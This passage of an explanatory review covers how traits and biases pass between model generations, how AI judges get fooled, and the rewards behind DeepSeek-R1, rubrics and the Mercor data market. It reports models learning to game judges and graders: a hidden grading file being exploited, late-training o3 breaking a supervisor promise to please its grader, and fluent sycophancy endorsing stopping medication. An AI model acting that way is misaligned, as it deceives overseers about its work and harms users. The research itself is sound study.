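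The researchers compared four ways of training. Ordinary fine-tuning pushes the model hardest towards words it considered unlikely. A weighted version multiplies each push by the model's probability for the word, so the push for a word with a 10% probability falls from 0.90 to 0.09. The other two methods add an anchor to each of these, which is a penalty for moving away from the base model's predictions.

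| Training method | Average success at round 6 | Later rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.2% | All three runs had stopped by round 8 |
| Ordinary with anchor | 3.0% | All three runs had stopped by round 8 |
| Weighted | 22.2% | Two of three runs reached round 10 |
| Weighted with anchor | 61.5% | All three runs reached round 10, averaging 92.3% |

The ordinary runs stopped because the models no longer succeeded often enough to supply data for the next round. The weighted runs improved quickly, then lost much of their early success. These results come from a single task with three runs per method, so the ranking may not hold elsewhere.

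The data from the failing chains was still usable. When Ng and Dodgson trained new models on the examples that had produced the weighted models' 22.2% success rate, this time with the anchor added, the average success rate was 66.8%. Runs that switched to the better method after round 3 had almost caught up by round 9, with 85.5% success against 85.8% for runs that had used it from the start. A developer who has saved the data from a failing chain may be able to recover by changing only how the next model trains on it.

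## Repeated fine-tuning: whether traits grow from one model to the next

Ng and Dodgson measured whether their models could still do a job after several rounds of training on earlier successes. But a model can stay competent while becoming more flattering or hostile, and the accumulation claim covers those changes too. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, planted traits in models and followed them through chains of successors. An operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing further. Most of the traits stayed level or faded, and traits grew reliably only under a kind of training that resembles updating a chatbot on its users' preferences.

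### Planting a trait

The seven traits were sycophancy, misalignment (here, a habit of giving reckless advice), hopelessness, misanthropy, superstitious optimism, mystical bliss and pessimism about Nvidia's shares. When a user complained of feeling invisible, the model with the mystical bliss trait replied that "the Spiral sees all".

The researchers gave an initial model a trait by fine-tuning it on AI-written examples of that trait, sometimes only a couple of dozen. This seed model then answered ordinary requests for advice about work, health and life. The researchers fine-tuned a fresh copy of the initial model on those answers, had the new model write the next set, and repeated the cycle, so only the text passed from one generation to the next.

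GPT-4o-mini graded each model's answers to 12 questions, scoring the trait from 1 to 100. A run counted as amplification if the score at cycle 4 or later was at least 15 points above the seed model's. Roe and colleagues chose 15 points to exceed the grader's noise, but this threshold misses slower growth, and a trait that starts above 85 cannot gain 15 points.

They also tested two other kinds of training. In one, models wrote free-form documents to simulate the AI-written web pages that future models will train on. The other was DPO.

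| Training | Each cycle starts from | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating chat answers | The initial model | Traits mostly persist or fade |
| Imitating documents | The initial model | 12 of 270 runs amplify |
| Imitating documents | The previous model | No clear amplification |
| DPO | The initial model | Almost no amplification |
| DPO | The previous model | Reliable amplification of some traits |

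With chat answers, small differences in the data changed the outcome. Superstitious optimism grew when the seed set had 24 examples and each later model learned from 30 or 40. With 26 seed examples, it had nearly disappeared by cycle 6. Bliss stayed steady when each generation learned from 250 or 1,000 examples, and in a longer test it lasted at least 20 cycles without growing.

Roe and colleagues then reran cases of growth under chat imitation. The trait grew in 43 of 170 runs when they kept the seed model and changed only the random numbers used afterwards, but in only one of 170 when they also retrained the seed model. The second result is weaker evidence that growth is rare, because the retrained seed model often failed to pick up the trait in the first place. For hopelessness, increasing the number of seed examples from 14 to 16 raised the seed model's score from about 5 to about 40.

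### Why restarting matters

In the DPO runs, the preferred answers came from the latest model and the rejected ones from the initial model, as if users always liked the newest version better. When each cycle continued from the previous model, optimism and bliss rose in most settings, sometimes to an extreme. Misanthropy rose moderately, and misalignment barely rose at all. When each cycle restarted from the initial model, the traits grew only under aggressive settings and stopped growing after the second cycle.

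Small increases in a trait compound when each cycle of fine-tuning starts from the previous cycle's model. Suppose 10% of a model's answers are mystical, and one cycle of DPO multiplies the odds of a mystical answer by 1.5. If the model is reset after each cycle, the share rises to about 14% and then returns to 10%. If each cycle continues from the last, ten cycles multiply the odds by about 58, and 87% of answers are mystical. The usual penalty for drift doesn't prevent this, because Roe and colleagues measured drift from the start of each cycle, so the penalty never applied to the total drift across cycles.

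Models that trained repeatedly on their own documents without restarting showed no growth in traits, so carrying the weights forward does not cause growth by itself. Each phrase appears in a model's output about as often as the model already predicts, so when the model trains on that output, the updates to its probabilities roughly cancel. DPO consistently moves the model towards its recent answers and away from older ones. Traits also grew when the rejected answers came from the model two cycles back instead of the initial one.

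### What growth does to the text

As a trait grew, the models usually became less coherent. The superstitious chat models ended up writing almost nothing but lucky emojis, which a grader looking for superstition will still score highly. Some of the hopeless ones apologised in a loop. Most of this happened when each generation learned from only a few dozen examples, so few that ordinary advice could drop out by chance, as rare material does in model collapse.

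Roe and colleagues regard this collapse as partial protection, since a developer would be unlikely to miss a model that answers in emojis. But when sycophancy grew, the answers stayed fluent while praising users for stopping their medication or choosing essential oils over surgery. Under continual DPO, most models also kept high coherence scores, although their sentences became much shorter. This is worrying because users often reward flattery, and a company that keeps updating one model on users' preferences is doing something close to continual DPO.

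### When a trait merely persists

Roe and colleagues find it encouraging that later models mostly showed a trait no more strongly than earlier ones. However, a trait only has to persist to support the worry that AI feedback freezes today's judgments in place. Every model in the 20-cycle bliss chain started without the trait and picked it up from its predecessor's text. In the earlier calculation, this means k was close to 1 and training added no new bias, so the trait neither grew nor went away. Larger datasets made it persist more reliably, and developers use far larger ones. But the chain had no human data, no quality filter and no examples of the opposite behaviour, any of which might have weakened the trait.

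Further training doesn't always remove a preference either. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained 11 versions of Llama-3.1-8B on different mixtures of Democratic and Republican answers to survey questions. A second round of ordinary fine-tuning on a roughly balanced mixture brought all 11 back to neutral. DPO on a balanced mixture changed them little, and the most partisan versions needed a clear majority of opposing answers to become neutral.

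Liu and colleagues also found that a single round of training exaggerated imbalances in the data, so models sided with the majority more often than their training examples did. Having the model reason before answering reduced this effect. If later models were trained on the exaggerated answers, the imbalance could grow with each generation, even under ordinary fine-tuning, but the researchers did not train successive models to test this.

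### A theory that predicts growth

Ordinary imitation should amplify bias in the long run, according to Ren, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution*. They draw on iterated learning, a theory from cognitive science about how a language changes as each generation learns it from the last. Each learner starts with a prior, which is a set of beliefs about what is likely before seeing any evidence. It sees examples from its predecessor and weighs the possible explanations by Bayes' rule:

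P(explanation given examples) ∝ P(examples given explanation) × P(explanation)

Each learner adopts the most probable explanation of the examples it receives and uses it to produce examples for the next learner. Ren and colleagues prove that if every learner has the same prior, the chain eventually settles on an explanation the prior favours, unless a filter rules it out.

A habit that the learner's prior disfavors can take a long time to disappear. Suppose a learner considers two possible habits, writing long answers 60% of the time or 40% of the time, and its prior gives the 60% habit a 70% chance. Its predecessor has the 40% habit. If the learner sees only one of its predecessor's answers, it adopts the 60% habit even when that answer is short, because 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 is more than 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18. If it sees 100 answers, the evidence usually outweighs the prior, and the 40% habit has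 only about a 4% chance of dying out in that generation. With 400 answers, the chance is below 1 in 10,000, so the habit could last for thousands of generations.

This fits Roe and colleagues' finding that larger datasets helped traits persist. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026), which extends the theory to fine-tuning, also reports that passing on as many as 50,000 passages slows the amplification of bias but doesn't stop it.

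The result also depends on each learner adopting the single most probable explanation. *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) recounts an older result that a chain converges to the prior itself when learners instead choose explanations at random in proportion to their probability. In the example, 70% of generations would then have the 60% habit in the long run, rather than all of them. The paper adds that neural networks are far from ideal Bayesian learners.

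Ren and colleagues and Roe and colleagues disagree less than they seem to, because they studied different biases. Ren and colleagues' theorem is about tendencies that every generation starts with. Roe and colleagues planted traits that the initial model mostly lacked, and the theorem predicts that such traits will fade unless the prior favours them. Roe and colleagues didn't check whether the initial model's own tendencies also grew.

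Experiments by Ren and colleagues suggest that traits might grow from one model to the next. To test this with language models' preference for common words, the researchers had a model invent acronyms over repeated rounds, showing it the previous round's acronyms each time. In a chain that began with 20 acronyms, the share that were common words rose from 20% to 94%. When a filter passed on only uncommon words, the share averaged 25%.

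They also ran several rounds of DPO without restarts, using another model to rank the answers by helpfulness. The answers kept getting longer. Telling the ranking model to prefer concise answers slowed this with little loss of helpfulness, but the researchers acknowledge that some biases will stay hidden and grow anyway.

### Traits carried by unrelated data

Deleting every example that shows a trait might not stop one model from passing it to the next. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described such an effect, called subliminal learning. They told a teacher model to love cats and had it continue lists of random numbers. They removed anything that wasn't a number and trained a student model on the rest, and the student then named cats as its favourite animal more often. The effect appeared only when teacher and student shared a base model, as successive versions of one company's chatbot easily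 could. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) finds that related traits can pass to the student as well.

The effect is fragile, however. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, traced it to low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a method that trains a small add-on and leaves the model's weights unchanged. With one size of add-on, a student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers about favourite animals, up from 9% before training. The effect vanished when the researchers used much smaller or larger add-ons or trained all the weights. It mostly disappeared if the standing instructions at the start of the conversation differed from those used in training. Roe and colleagues also used LoRA, so their results may not carry over to full fine-tuning either.

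Liu and colleagues' work casts doubt on the shared-base condition. They had Llama "teacher" models, each leaning towards one group's opinions, answer school maths problems, common-sense puzzles and exam questions. They then trained small Llama, Qwen and OLMo "student" models on the answers. When two teachers had opposing leanings, their students came to differ in the same direction. This happened in every model family, though the effect was weakest for Qwen. Exam answers might reflect a teacher's leanings, since some of the questions concern morality and politics, but it is much harder to see how solutions to arithmetic problems would. A developer who screens AI-written data for opinions could therefore still pass some on to the next model.

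### When a model judges itself

The cheapest way to get feedback is to have the model being trained judge its own answers. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), by Yuan and colleagues, had a model score several of its own answers and then learn to prefer the highest-scoring one to the lowest. This risks reinforcing the model's biases as a judge. *Pride and Prejudice* (2024) found that when models such as GPT-4 repeatedly revised their own work, they overrated it more with each round, mainly because their ratings kept rising after the work had stopped improving.

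An outside check helps keep later generations consistent with the original data. In one of Ren and colleagues' experiments, a version of GPT-3.5 inferred a rule from eight examples and passed new examples down a chain. With imitation alone, the final rule fitted an average of 4.8 of the original eight. The average rose to 7.0 when the model checked its rule against the original examples in each generation, and to 7.7 when a program did the checking.

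In *J-Zero*, Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026) looked for a way to keep training the judge without relying on the judge's own opinions. One model writes difficult tasks, a second solves them and a third judges the solutions. Between rounds, the researchers train the judge on pairs of answers, which they label according to how each answer was produced. They assume that the solver's answer is better than the task-writer's, because only the solver has practised answering. They also assume that an answer assembled from solved subtasks is better than one written in a single attempt.

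These assumptions don't always hold. When Claude Opus 4.8 checked the labels, the solver's answers won 88% of comparisons at first and about 66% later. The assembled answers won only 21% in the first iteration, which means most of those labels were wrong, but 70% to 80% towards the end.

With a frozen judge, the solver improved for about three iterations and then levelled off. With the updated judge, it kept improving through all ten iterations, finishing 1.7 points higher on tasks with checkable answers and 4.4 points higher on open-ended ones. The frozen judge's errors didn't compound here, but the judge did limit how good the solver could get.

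The judge in Chu and colleagues' method began as a published reward model already trained on curated preferences, although they say the method starts from zero data. They measured answer quality but did not track traits. Answers assembled from subtasks are probably longer, so the judge may have learned to favour length.

Many models favour other models' writing over their own. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, had 20 models choose between their own answers and other models' answers of about equal quality. A choice counted only if the model stuck to it when the order was reversed. The researchers then took how often a model picked its own answer and subtracted how often it picked a given answer when neither was its own.

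Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers and three showed no clear preference. LongCat-Flash-Chat, from the Chinese company Meituan, chose its own answer 74% of the time, 31 points above its baseline. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so 19% of the time, 23 points below its baseline. These figures depend on GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's judgments of which answers were equally good. If those two models overrate Claude's writing, Claude could look biased against itself when it is only judging more accurately. On a set of deliberately difficult pairs, human experts agreed with the two models about 80% of the time on whether the answers were equally good.

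Self-preference matters more when a judge compares different models or versions, because it can't determine the choice between two answers by the same model. A judge that always favoured the newest version would provide the steady preference that made traits grow under continual DPO. A judge biased against its own kind of writing would have the opposite effect.

### When users repeat what models tell them

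Developers rely on fresh human data to correct inherited errors, but this works less well if people have already absorbed the models' views. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop in which a model learns beliefs from its users, repeats them to other users with an air of authority, and later learns them again from those users. Qiu, He and colleagues argue that this could eventually lock a whole population into a false belief.

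In their mathematical model, N − 1 people and one AI try to estimate a number. Each person gets noisy evidence, tells the AI their current estimate, and then updates on the AI's combined answer. They treat that answer as independent evidence, although it already contains their own view, so they count the same evidence twice. If the AI gives each person's view a weight of λ₁ and each person gives the AI's a weight of λ₂, one trip around the loop multiplies the echo by

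(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂

When this product is above 1, the echo grows faster than new evidence arrives, and early errors become permanent. With 100 users, weights just above 0.1 are enough. But this assumes that the AI adds up its users' views as if each were separate evidence. If it averaged them, λ₁ would be 1/(N − 1) and the product would equal λ₂, so lock-in would require people to trust the AI more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues accept that people tend to give each voice less weight as a group grows.

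They also simulated 100 people with GPT-4.1 Nano, using opinions from a Reddit debating forum. The simulated people repeatedly consulted an authority, simulated by the same model, that summarised the group's views. On all four topics, opinions converged near one end of the scale. The simulated people received no new evidence, and because one model simulated everyone, the convergence may partly reflect the model's own biases.

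The real-world evidence comes from WildChat, a year of conversations between about 167,000 people and ChatGPT models. Qiu and colleagues measured the variety of moral, political and religious ideas in the users' messages. Over time, variety fell among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. On the main measure, the trend turned downward each of the three times the site switched to a newer model version. When the researchers followed individual heavy users, all six measures pointed to a loss of variety after updates, but only two were statistically significant. A new version can change what people use a chatbot for, and less varied messages don't mean users hold false beliefs. Qiu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and say they don't know why the drops occurred.

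## DeepSeek-R1: rewards that a program can check

When models learn from each other's judgments, or from users who repeat those judgments, there is no independent check on which answers are right. For some tasks, a program can provide one by comparing an answer with a key or running code against tests. If cheap AI feedback removes the incentive to build better supervision, we would expect developers with a good AI judge to neglect such checks. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had its own capable AI judge by the end of 2024, but it still used programs to check answers when training its models to reason.

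### An answer key and a compiler

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes two models. DeepSeek trained the first, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning alone, without human examples of reasoning. It used GRPO, the algorithm from the trivia experiment, and the model generated 16 answers to each question. A maths answer earned a reward of 1 if its final result matched the reference and 0 if it didn't. For programming problems, the system ran the model's code against test cases. A second reward went to answers that separated the reasoning from the result in the required format, but neither reward depended on whether the reasoning was good.

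Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a maths competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average competitor's score.

DeepSeek gives two reasons for not using a learned reward model here. In long training runs, models exploit flaws in the reward model to score well without doing the task better, which researchers call reward hacking. Retraining the reward model to fix the flaws takes more computing power and complicates the process. The company also tried reward models that grade each step of the reasoning, and reports the same problem.

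This is evidence against the displacement claim, but it's weaker than it looks because the better signal was also the cheapest. Training R1-Zero required grading 512 answers a step, or about 5.3 million in all. At Lambert's prices, this would have cost more than $5 million with human graders and up to $53,000 with an AI judge, while comparing two numbers costs almost nothing. People had also already done the expensive work of writing the problems, for use in exams and competitions. DeepSeek's choice therefore doesn't show whether a company would pay extra for a better signal.

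The need for checkable answers also determined which problems the models practised on. R1's training data included 26,000 maths questions with definite answers and 22,000 multiple-choice science questions. It excluded mathematical proofs because DeepSeek found it difficult to determine whether a proof was correct.

For programming problems, DeepSeek used AI to build the checks. The contest sites it drew on don't publish their test cases, so an earlier model, DeepSeek-V2.5, wrote programs that generated new ones. The team then filtered these tests using solutions that people had previously submitted, discarding tests that gave wrong results on correct solutions and keeping those that exposed faults in incorrect ones.

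### Where DeepSeek still used a judge

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, and its training had covered little beyond reasoning tasks. To make the second model, R1, DeepSeek added example answers and a further stage of reinforcement learning with two learned reward models, one for safety and one for helpfulness. DeepSeek-V3 produced the helpfulness labels by comparing each pair of answers four times in random order. DeepSeek kept 66,000 pairs with a clear winner and kept the preferred and rejected answers similar in length to guard against the bias towards long answers.

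Even so, it used these preference rewards only in the last 400 of the stage's 1,700 steps, because longer use risked reward hacking. In one run with the helpfulness model, the reward kept rising while the chat model got worse at programming-contest problems.

That final stage barely changed R1's AIME score but raised its AlpacaEval 2.0 score from 62% to 88%, though some of that gain may reflect agreement between two AI judges. People also liked the finished model, which tied for first on Chatbot Arena in a ranking that adjusts for style.

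### Wrong answers that look right

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) shows how quickly a judge can fail when a model trains against it. Zhou had a small Qwen model answer grade-school maths questions, judge its own answers without an answer key, and train by DPO to prefer the answers it had accepted. The model had to answer without its usual reasoning, which kept its accuracy at about 20%. Zhou checked the real results against a hidden answer key that was not used in training.

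After two rounds, the judge accepted 94% of answers, up from 72%, but accuracy was still 20%. The judge accepted 91% of the wrong answers, up from 65%. In a control run that rewarded answers matching the answer key, accuracy rose by about 3 points and the judge's acceptance rate did not inflate.

Accuracy didn't improve because most of the accepted answers were wrong from the start. With 79% of all answers wrong and 65% of those accepted, about 72% of accepted answers were wrong before training began. By Feng and colleagues' formula, right answers would have outnumbered wrong ones among those accepted only if fewer than about 60% of all answers had been wrong.

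A little algebra also shows when the danger is greatest. If a is the model's accuracy, f the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts and m the share of right answers it rejects, then

acceptance rate − accuracy = (1 − a) × f − a × m

The difference can never exceed 1 − a. A model that is right 90% of the time can mislead its judge about at most 10% of its answers, while one that is right 20% of the time can mislead it about up to 80%. When Zhou let the model reason before answering, it was right about 84% of the time and the difference was only 9 points. Judges are therefore least reliable on tasks the model can't yet do well, where it most needs good feedback.

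Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small Qwen models with GRPO on the same kind of problem, in 12 pairings with different judges. Average accuracy on new questions never rose by more than 4 points in any pairing. The smaller model's results after 150 steps show what happened instead.

| Source of reward | Answers the judge accepts | Answers that are right |
|---|---|---|
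| OLMo-2 judge, 1 billion parameters | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |
| Qwen2.5 judge, 1.5 billion | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| Qwen2.5 judge, 3 billion | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Qwen2.5 judge, 7 billion | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |
| Answer key | – | 33% → 32% |

The smaller model didn't clearly benefit from the answer key either, so the judges can't be the only cause of its lack of progress. The larger model gained 5.4 points with the key.

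The mistakes can be very simple. In one answer that the 7-billion-parameter judge accepted, the model correctly worked out that three children had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, then gave the total as 31.

Within a model family, larger judges were harder to fool. Wang's results fit better with the judge's own accuracy being the main factor than with the gap in ability between judge and student, which some researchers expect to matter most. In one planned comparison, the judge with the larger advantage over its student was fooled 3.5 times sooner. Twelve pairings are too few to be conclusive. Nearly all the judges were also at least as large as their students, so the results provide little evidence about the case that worries oversight researchers most, in which the student is far more capable than its judge.

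A model also has to use a loophole by chance before training can reinforce it. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) describes a judge built to accept any maths answer that lacked the usual box around the result. The model began to exploit this at step 150, after the judge had accepted about 300 such answers. In a run whose model had not been seeded with the habit of omitting the box, only five of 76,800 answers did so, and the model did not learn to exploit the loophole. A judge can therefore look safe with one model and fail with another that writes differently.

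### Better instructions, more judges, or an answer first

Rewriting an AI judge's instructions may not make its scores reliable. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a self-improving agent that raised its score from 23.1% to 80.0%, largely by imitating keywords that its judge rewarded. The researchers also spent six rounds trying to improve a judge of code quality, comparing it with expert labels on 54 code repositories. Refining its prompt didn't solve the problem, and the judge could still underweight or ignore an instruction.

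A panel of judges doesn't solve the problem either. Zhou required judges from three model families to agree before accepting an answer. On average over three runs, the panel accepted 44% of the wrong answers at first and 65% after the model had trained with only its own judgment as the reward. When the panel supplied the reward, its acceptance of wrong answers rose from 41% to 73%. The model had learned to produce wrong answers that all three judges accepted, and a larger judge outside the panel also accepted wrong answers more often.

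Making the judge write its own answer before using the model's answer did work. After the first round of training, a judge told to recompute the result still accepted 72% of wrong answers, but it accepted 1.2% when it had to commit to its own answer first. An independent judge accepts a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake itself. This judge could solve 93% of the problems, so it should have accepted at most 7% of the wrong answers if it was working independently. The 72% rate means that seeing the model's answer had influenced it.

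DeepSeek had taken a similar precaution by instructing DeepSeek-V3 to write its own answer before comparing the other two. But the reward model trained on V3's verdicts only produces a score, so it can't write an answer first.

The method also needs a judge that can do the task. On programming problems, a judge with 1.7 billion parameters did slightly worse when it had to commit to its own program first, because most of its programs were wrong, while one with 8 billion did better. The method also needs short answers that a program can compare, and a judge that doesn't share the model's mistakes. A capable judge can then replace a missing answer key, but not for essays, which have no short answer to compare.

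### Models that learn what the grader wants

A stricter check makes cheating harder, but training can still teach a model to prioritize passing the check over doing the task. Whenever the grader rewards good work, a model that aims to do the task well behaves the same way as one that aims to satisfy the grader. To tell them apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, changed what models believed about their grader.

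They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. They fine-tuned two copies of each version, each on a different set of invented documents. One set said that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other said the reverse. They then gave each copy a programming task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

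| Version of o3 | Breaks the promise if the grader rewards finishing | Breaks it if the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The effect of the belief grew from 16 points to 78. Later versions also sided with the grader more often on average across 14 programming tests, though the strength of the trend varied by test. OpenAI also gives its finished models safety training, so these figures don't describe the o3 that people used.

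Grading programs are vulnerable to this too. One model found a hidden grading file in its workspace and added irrelevant code because the file checked for it. An answer key would have kept Zhou's judge from accepting wrong sums. But even a correct key gives full marks to both a model that solves problems and one that pursues reward, so the scores can't be used to tell them apart. Højmark and colleagues argue that a model that pursues reward may behave badly when there is no grader or when the grader can be fooled.

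### Cheaper proofs

DeepSeek left proofs out of R1's training, but proofs are easy to check if they're written in a formal language. A small program can check every step and reject the proof if any step fails. This is a powerful oversight method because the reader doesn't have to trust the author or be able to come up with the proof. People rarely applied it to software because writing the proofs took so long. Verifying the seL4 operating system kernel took 20 person-years.

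AI has made this kind of work much cheaper. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Anthropic reports that Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries in a project with Theorem. In some cases it first had to fix bugs. One proof shows that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size.

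The two efforts aren't directly comparable, because seL4's proof covers the kernel's full specified behaviour and the new proofs cover narrower properties. Still, cheap AI labour produced a stricter check than most of these libraries would otherwise have had, which is close to the opposite of displacement. People still need to decide which properties are worth proving, because a program can be free of memory errors and still give the wrong answer, and an AI-written specification can leave out the property that matters.

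### When the tests are wrong

Checks made by people can also be faulty. In the benchmark SWE-bench Verified, models try to fix real bugs in open-source software, and tests check their fixes. Professional developers had screened the problems to remove unfair ones, but OpenAI said in February that the benchmark had lost its value, partly because models had seen some of the problems in training and partly because many of the tests it audited rejected correct solutions (Epoch AI, 2026, *SWE-bench Verified*).

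DeepSeek trained R1 on 8,000 broadly similar problems taken from real GitHub issues. A test that accepts only one fix penalizes a model for finding another that works, so the model learns to guess what the test's author had in mind. The flawed trivia answer key did similar harm. Developers can find wrong rejections fairly easily by reading a strong model's failures, but when a test accepts bad code, there is no failure to read.

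Many other tasks, such as giving advice, have no single right answer to test for.

### Rubrics as rewards

Rubrics make grading such tasks somewhat more like checking against an answer key. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), a model uses a question and a reference answer to write a weighted list of criteria. It marks some as essential, such as critical facts and safety checks, and others as optional, and it can add common mistakes to avoid. The reward is the weighted share of the criteria that an answer meets. An answer that meets criteria worth 5 and 3 points but misses one worth 2 gets a reward of 0.8.

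*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses a program to check each criterion where possible and relies on a model's judgment only for the rest.

The best evidence on whether rubrics work comes from Scale AI, a company that sells training data. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model on medical and scientific questions, with either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B) applying the rubrics. At regular intervals, they took the criteria that the judge had just begun to mark as satisfied and used three leading models from different companies to check its judgments.

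With the weak judge, the share of new credits that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the model trained by the weak judge peaked at step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain, while the model trained by the strong judge kept improving. Both judges made the same kinds of mistakes in similar proportions. They often gave credit when an answer met only half of a two-part criterion or just mentioned the right topic.

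A strong judge therefore helps, but it can't make up for gaps in the rubric. Judges using the rubrics preferred the trained model, while judges comparing the answers without them preferred the original. Training had made answers more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. Writing a criterion that an answer should mention some fact is easy, but listing everything it should leave out is much harder. The reference judges were AI models too, though they agreed with human graders about as well as human graders agree with each other.

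Mahmoud and colleagues also note that developers often use weak judges partly because the strong judge costs much more to run. This is small but direct evidence for the displacement claim, because here the low price of a worse judge keeps a better one out of use.

### Teaching critics on tasks with answers

*Kimi K2* (Moonshot AI, 2025) describes another approach, in which a model judges its own answers to open-ended requests against rubrics. Throughout training, Moonshot updates this judge with results from tasks that a program can check, hoping that as it gets better at recognising sound reasoning in maths and code, it will also get better at recognising it elsewhere.

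Developers can also train a judge by rewarding it when it picks the answer that people preferred. But Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *EnGRICH* that this is a weak check. A judge choosing between two answers earns the reward half the time by guessing, whereas a model that guesses the answer to a maths problem almost never does. Training can therefore reinforce a nonsensical critique that happens to end with the right choice.

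Li and colleagues used 60,000 comparisons, 12,000 of which came with a human-written critique. They trained a second model on those critiques to list the points a good critique should cover, then rewarded the judge for covering those points as well as for choosing correctly. The judge did better across seven benchmarks than one trained on the labels alone. But these benchmarks use a fixed set of answers, so they don't measure how the judge would perform after a model had trained against it. Zhou's judge looked much better before that kind of training than after it.

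Evidence from writing tasks is harder to interpret. In *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026) trained a critic with 8 billion parameters to give advice that a particular writing model could act on. It outperformed a 120-billion-parameter critic that lacked this training, and when the critic and writer were trained in turn, the writer's score on one test rose from 72.3 to 76.7. But a model judged whether the advice had helped, and models did much of the final scoring, so the writer may only have learned to produce text that AI judges score highly.

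### Easy signals and hard ones

According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek still uses simple rules and test cases for tasks that are easy to verify. For other tasks, it has replaced the conventional reward model, which needs a lot of human annotation, with rubrics. The model being trained also acts as the judge, and reinforcement learning improves its judging along with its answers. DeepSeek says this gives "highly robust scoring" with only a minimal set of human annotations.

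Reward hacking pushed DeepSeek towards better supervision, but the form of that supervision depended on what was available. In maths and programming, the company could replace the judge with a more reliable and cheaper check. In harder areas, it built a more elaborate AI judge and used fewer human labels. Zhou's experiments give reason to be cautious about a model that judges itself, although V4's judge has rubrics and training in how to judge, which Zhou's lacked.

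This is to be expected if developers respond to failures they can see. Checking a math answer against the key reveals an error immediately, and reward hacking lowered R1's programming scores, which DeepSeek was already tracking. Bad advice that its judge scores highly may not be as easy to detect. To find it, a developer has to pay someone who knows the subject, and often the same people have to write the rubrics.

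## Mercor and the market for expert judgment

AI developers find many of these experts through outside companies. One of the fastest-growing is Mercor, which three 19-year-olds founded in 2023 as a recruitment platform that used AI to interview engineers. It switched to supplying professionals who could produce training data because so many AI developers asked for them. Mercor's rapid growth suggests that cheap AI feedback has not simply replaced human judgment. If it had, the companies that sell human judgment should have shrunk since 2023, when AI labels became good enough for much of the work. Over the same period, the trade has moved from simple comparisons towards work that takes a specialist.

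### Where the revenue figures come from

The best figures for Mercor are in The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*, which is based on the company's financial documents. Gross revenue in the first half of 2026 was $614 million, 70% more than in all of 2025. That implies revenue of about $360 million for 2025, so the annual pace had more than tripled. Two years earlier, the company had taken in $10 million, according to The Information. About 91% of the revenue in the first half of 2026 came from companies that develop foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT.

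Mercor's gross revenue includes the money it passes on to contractors. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026) relays more from the same documents and puts the contractors' share at about two thirds, or roughly $400 million in six months. (The article wrongly describes the 70% as growth over the same half of 2025.) This fits with The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), which reports that Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day. At a cent each, $4 million would buy 400 million AI labels.

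Mercor's revenue has kept rising, and Sacra, an investment-research firm, estimates that it had reached $3 billion a year by the end of October. In November, Mercor's chief executive announced in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026) that investors had valued the company at $20 billion.

Figures for its older rivals are less detailed. Forbes' *Inside Scale AI’s Business After Meta’s Bombshell $14 Billion Deal* (2026) gives Scale AI's own revenue figures of $870 million for 2024 and just under $1 billion for 2025. Surge AI had revenue of $1.2 billion in 2024, according to a 2025 Forbes figure cited in *Meet Edwin Chen, MIT graduate and youngest billionaire* (Nguyen, 2025).

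Only part of Scale's growth comes from spending on human data. After Meta bought 49% of the company in 2025, its new management shifted investment from data labelling to building AI applications for businesses and governments. *Meta-Backed Scale AI Cuts Dozens of Frontier Data Jobs in Fresh Restructuring* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in December 2026 Scale cut dozens of jobs from the team that serves leading AI laboratories, though the company says it is still investing in that work. The cuts could mean that developers need fewer people, or that Meta's competitors have moved to Mercor or Surge because they no longer want to share their training plans with a company almost half owned by Meta. If the second explanation is right, some of Mercor's growth came from Scale's business, and the market as a whole has grown more slowly than Mercor has.

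### What developers buy now

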